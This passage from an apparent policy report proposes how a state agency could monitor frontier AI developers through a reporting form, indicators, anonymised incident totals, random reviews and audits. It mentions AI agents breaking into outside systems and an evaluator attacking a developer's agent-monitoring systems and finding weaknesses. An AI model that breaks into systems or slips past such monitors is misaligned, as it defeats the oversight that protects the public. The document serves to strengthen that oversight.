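Blumenau and colleagues also recommend calculating in advance how large an effect the data could detect. A simple version for six companies assumes that each is equally likely to improve or decline by chance. At least five would then improve about 11 per cent of the time (7/64). The plan can therefore include a warning in 2027 that even five improvements out of six would be weak evidence of a real change.

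### The form and the core indicators

The core could consist of ten indicators spread across the four levels of disclosure, commitment, practice and outcome:

| Level | Indicator | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Share of the ten required topics that the framework covers | Published framework |
| Disclosure | Share of material framework changes with a published justification within 30 days | Company website |
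| Disclosure | Share of new frontier models with a complete transparency report on release day | Company website |
| Commitment | Number of binding promises in the framework, and their share of all promises | Published framework |
| Commitment | Strict silent revision rate | Framework and changelog |
| Practice | Median working days that outside evaluators had with a new model before release | Form, checked with evaluators |
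| Practice | Share of internal agent hours covered by monitoring | Form |
| Practice | Share of ten randomly chosen promises that the company can show it kept | Detailed review |
| Outcome | Break-ins to outside systems by the company's own models, in total and per million agent hours | Form |
| Outcome | Deaths, serious injuries and financial losses to which a frontier model materially contributed | Form, court records, victims |

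The form needs only about ten short questions. They would cover agent hours in a few categories of work, when evaluators first received each model, and when each incident happened and was discovered. They should also cover all break-ins, including those below the legal threshold for a critical safety incident.

Every question needs separate boxes for "zero", "we do not count this", "does not apply" and "we decline to answer". eSafety's *Tech giants are still making minimal efforts to tackle the growing scourge* reported that Apple's services and YouTube were not tracking how many user reports of child sexual abuse they received. If a form allowed only a number or a blank, readers could not distinguish a company that had no incidents from one that had never looked. A company that moves from "we do not count this" to "three" has probably improved its record keeping, so the agency should not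 report the change as three more incidents.

### Collection, coding and corrections

Companies would fill in the form every three months. This matches the default schedule for summaries of internal-use risk and spares staff from reconstructing events from a year earlier. The agency would save public documents as they appear. It should publish only once a year, because with so few companies a quarterly figure would mostly reflect chance variation. Each report should still come out quickly, unlike eSafety's first three, which each appeared roughly seven or eight months after the period they covered.

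Two coders should score each framework separately, and a third should settle disagreements. The agency would publish the first two coders' rate of agreement on each indicator and exclude any indicator below Krippendorff's minimum from its headline findings. Each year the coders should also rescore a few old documents without seeing the earlier scores. If they give a 2027 framework a lower score than their predecessors did, the coding standard has drifted. A language model could do some of the first scoring, but one of the two coders should be a person.

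Both companies and the agency will make mistakes. After eSafety published its October 2023 report, X Corp. said that one of its answers had been wrong because of an "inadvertent error", and eSafety published the revised answer alongside the original report. An AI agency should likewise keep the old figure visible, give the new one with the date and reason for the change, and recalculate any affected trend. Before publication, companies should have perhaps three weeks to correct facts, but no say over the conclusions.

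Even the dates of a period need checking. The first eSafety report gives 15 June 2024 as the start of its baseline period, but the regulator's website gives 15 July. If users filed reports at a steady rate, six months would produce 20 per cent more reports than five, so a reader who used the wrong date could mistake that difference for a trend.

### Publishing totals when few companies report

The state laws require anonymised incident totals, and small totals are hard to anonymise. eSafety omitted figures of ten or fewer from a graph of extortion complaints. The same rule would probably suppress every AI incident count for years.

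A better rule is to publish an exact total only if at least three companies reported an incident. A company that subtracts its own count then learns only the sum of at least two others. That sum can still reveal too much if one company reported most of the incidents. If the counts are 1, 1 and 10, either of the smaller companies can subtract its own report from the total of 12. It knows that at least two other companies reported the remaining 11, so none of them reported more than ten, which is the largest company's actual count. The agency should therefore also withhold the exact total when a single company accounts for more than, say, 80 per cent of it.

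In those cases the agency can publish a range, such as "one to nine", and choose the ranges before it sees the data. It must also check that readers cannot work out a hidden figure from the rest of a table. If the total is 12 and the table shows nine cyber incidents but hides the only other category, the missing number is three. Companies could also agree to let the agency publish their individual figures. OpenAI and Anthropic have already described incidents under their own names, so some companies might agree.

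### Checking what companies report

Illinois's audits will provide the first regular outside check, from 2028. Officials in California and New York can read the published versions and compare them with their own forms. If an auditor finds that a company skipped a promised review, and the company told New York it carried out every review, officials there can ask about the discrepancy. Cooley warns companies that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" or evidence in lawsuits. That makes the reports useful to a monitor but also gives companies a reason to press for cautious wording.

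Random reviews would cover answers that the auditors do not examine. Ten questions a quarter produce 40 answers per company each year. Suppose that a company misstates three of them and the agency asks for the records behind eight chosen at random. The chance of missing all three is:

(32 × 31 × 30) / (40 × 39 × 38) ≈ 0.50

The agency would therefore catch at least one false answer about half the time. If the company misstated three answers every year, the agency would have about a 94 per cent chance of catching at least one over four years. Both figures assume that the records are genuine and that the company hands them over, which SB 53 does not generally require. To learn whether closer scrutiny changes companies' behaviour, the agency can choose by lottery which ones receive extra reviews first.

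Some events go unrecorded, so the agency also needs information from staff. In California, whistleblower complaints go to the attorney general and incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, so the two offices would need an agreement to compare them without revealing who complained. A complaint can show the agency where to look, but a year without complaints is weak evidence that nothing went wrong, because staff may not know about a problem or may be afraid to report it.

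Outside evaluators can go further by testing a company's safeguards directly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two trials in which evaluators worked inside a company. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. METR and Redwood Research later had six days on site at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They could not query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

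The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host more such assessments. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. A monitoring agency could use those reports to check the answers on its form, particularly the share of agent hours that a company says it monitors. Charnock and colleagues also discuss unannounced visits, which would make it harder for a company to prepare only the systems it expects evaluators to see.

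A procedural audit can establish that a company had a rule and followed it, but it cannot replace this kind of testing. An auditor might confirm that Anthropic's monitoring system existed, that it ran every day and that someone reviewed its alerts, but all of that could have been true in March while the weaknesses METR found remained. A procedural audit also cannot show that a danger threshold is in the right place, that a test brought out everything a model could do, or that the records are complete.

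*Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four levels of assurance to make such limits explicit. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. The best current practice reaches only the first level, and the paper proposes the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Only the fourth would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company, and neither the third nor the fourth was feasible in January 2026. The agency should state the level beside every audited figure, so that readers do not mistake a paperwork check for proof of safety.

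### How to word the findings

Careless verbs can undo careful measurement. The 1991 edition of GAO's *Designing Evaluations*, a guide from the US Government Accountability Office, distinguishes descriptive, normative and causal questions. A normative question compares what happened with a standard, as when an agency reports that four of six companies met a deadline. For changes over time, the agency needs wording at three strengths. The figures in these examples are invented:

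| Strength | Sample wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Description | "Five companies gave outside evaluators a median of 14 working days with new models in 2030, up from nine in 2028." | The same measure and the same companies in both years |
| Association | "Testing time rose after the 2029 reporting rule took effect and had not been rising before. A major incident occurred in the same year, so these figures cannot show which was responsible." | Several earlier measurements, exact dates and a list of other possible causes |
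| Causal contribution | "The reporting rule contributed to longer testing at two of the five companies. Plans at both companies cite the rule as a reason for the extension. The evidence does not show how many days it added." | Records of individual decisions, and evidence against the main alternatives |

Annual reports should normally describe only associations. The independent evaluators could use the third wording in year five if the records support it. Process tracing and contribution analysis could supply the evidence, but the UK government advises against contribution analysis where a policy's implementation or results vary widely. Developers write their own frameworks and may respond to the law very differently, so the evaluators should reach a conclusion for each company before trying to reach one for the industry.

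The same discipline would have improved eSafety's claims. "Snap's median response time fell from 90 minutes to 11" is a description based on the company's own figures. To say that the notices contributed to the fall, eSafety would need evidence of why Snap made the change.

### Objections

The routine work would cost little. The silent revision study coded 710 commitments in 12 pairs of documents. If six companies each revised their frameworks twice a year, the agency would have a similar number to code. Two coders who each spent five minutes on every commitment would need about 118 hours in total, or roughly three weeks of one person's time. Reading 24 forms a year would add little. Detailed reviews and the final evaluation would cost much more, because they need people who understand how the companies' systems work. New York and Illinois charge large developers fees to help pay for administering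 their laws, as Cooley notes. The states could reduce the companies' costs by agreeing on a single form.

Trade secrets are a harder problem because some of the most useful answers are commercially sensitive. For example, exact agent hours could reveal how far a company has automated its research. The agency can collect the exact number in confidence and publish a range. eSafety published named companies' answers but withheld commercial secrets, as well as the signals companies use to spot offenders, which offenders could exploit. For outside assessments, Charnock and colleagues would let companies remove sensitive details but not findings that are merely embarrassing. Evaluators would then say whether the deletions affected the conclusions. An agency could apply the same rule to its form and publish how many answers each company withheld.

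There is good evidence for the worry about box-ticking. Google added a way to report harmful content within Google Messages, and eSafety listed this among the improvements in its third report. Yet Google received no reports of child sexual abuse through the service anywhere in the world during the period. The feature may have been available for only part of that time, but eSafety also called the form lengthy and complicated. A yes-or-no indicator would have recorded the feature as a clear success. Similarly, almost all the Australian teenagers who received a warning from Snap opened the message anyway, and only 0.3 per cent reported or blocked the sender. The agency should therefore ask whether a safeguard existed, how often people used it and what happened when they did.

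The programme could also become obsolete before it ends. Skype closed in May 2025, three months after introducing a tool to detect abuse in video calls, and AI products can change faster than that. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that changes to an AI system can make parts of an audit misleading within days or weeks, and proposes that each finding lapse when the conditions it depends on change. For example, a finding about a company's monitoring might lapse when the company replaces the monitor or starts using a much more capable model internally. Optional questions that change each year can cover new risks, but they can't guarantee that the core questions will still matter in 2032. The risk of obsolescence is a good reason to publish useful results every year instead of saving the main conclusions for the end.

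### A version for a small office

An office with one or two staff could run a smaller programme by sending the form once a year, using five indicators instead of ten, and having a second person score one document in five. Blumenau and colleagues suggest that a small evaluation may need only a short plan, an internal archive, and a final report that clearly explains its choices and uncertainty. The office should also send a dated copy of the plan to an outside body, such as a university library, so that it can prove what it intended to measure.

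Such an office should limit itself to descriptions and simple compliance findings, and leave causal questions to outside researchers. If it has to cut further, it should drop the scoring and keep the archive and the annual form. Researchers can score a saved framework in 2032, but they may be unable to recover one that a company deleted in 2028, or to find out how many hours the company's agents worked that year.
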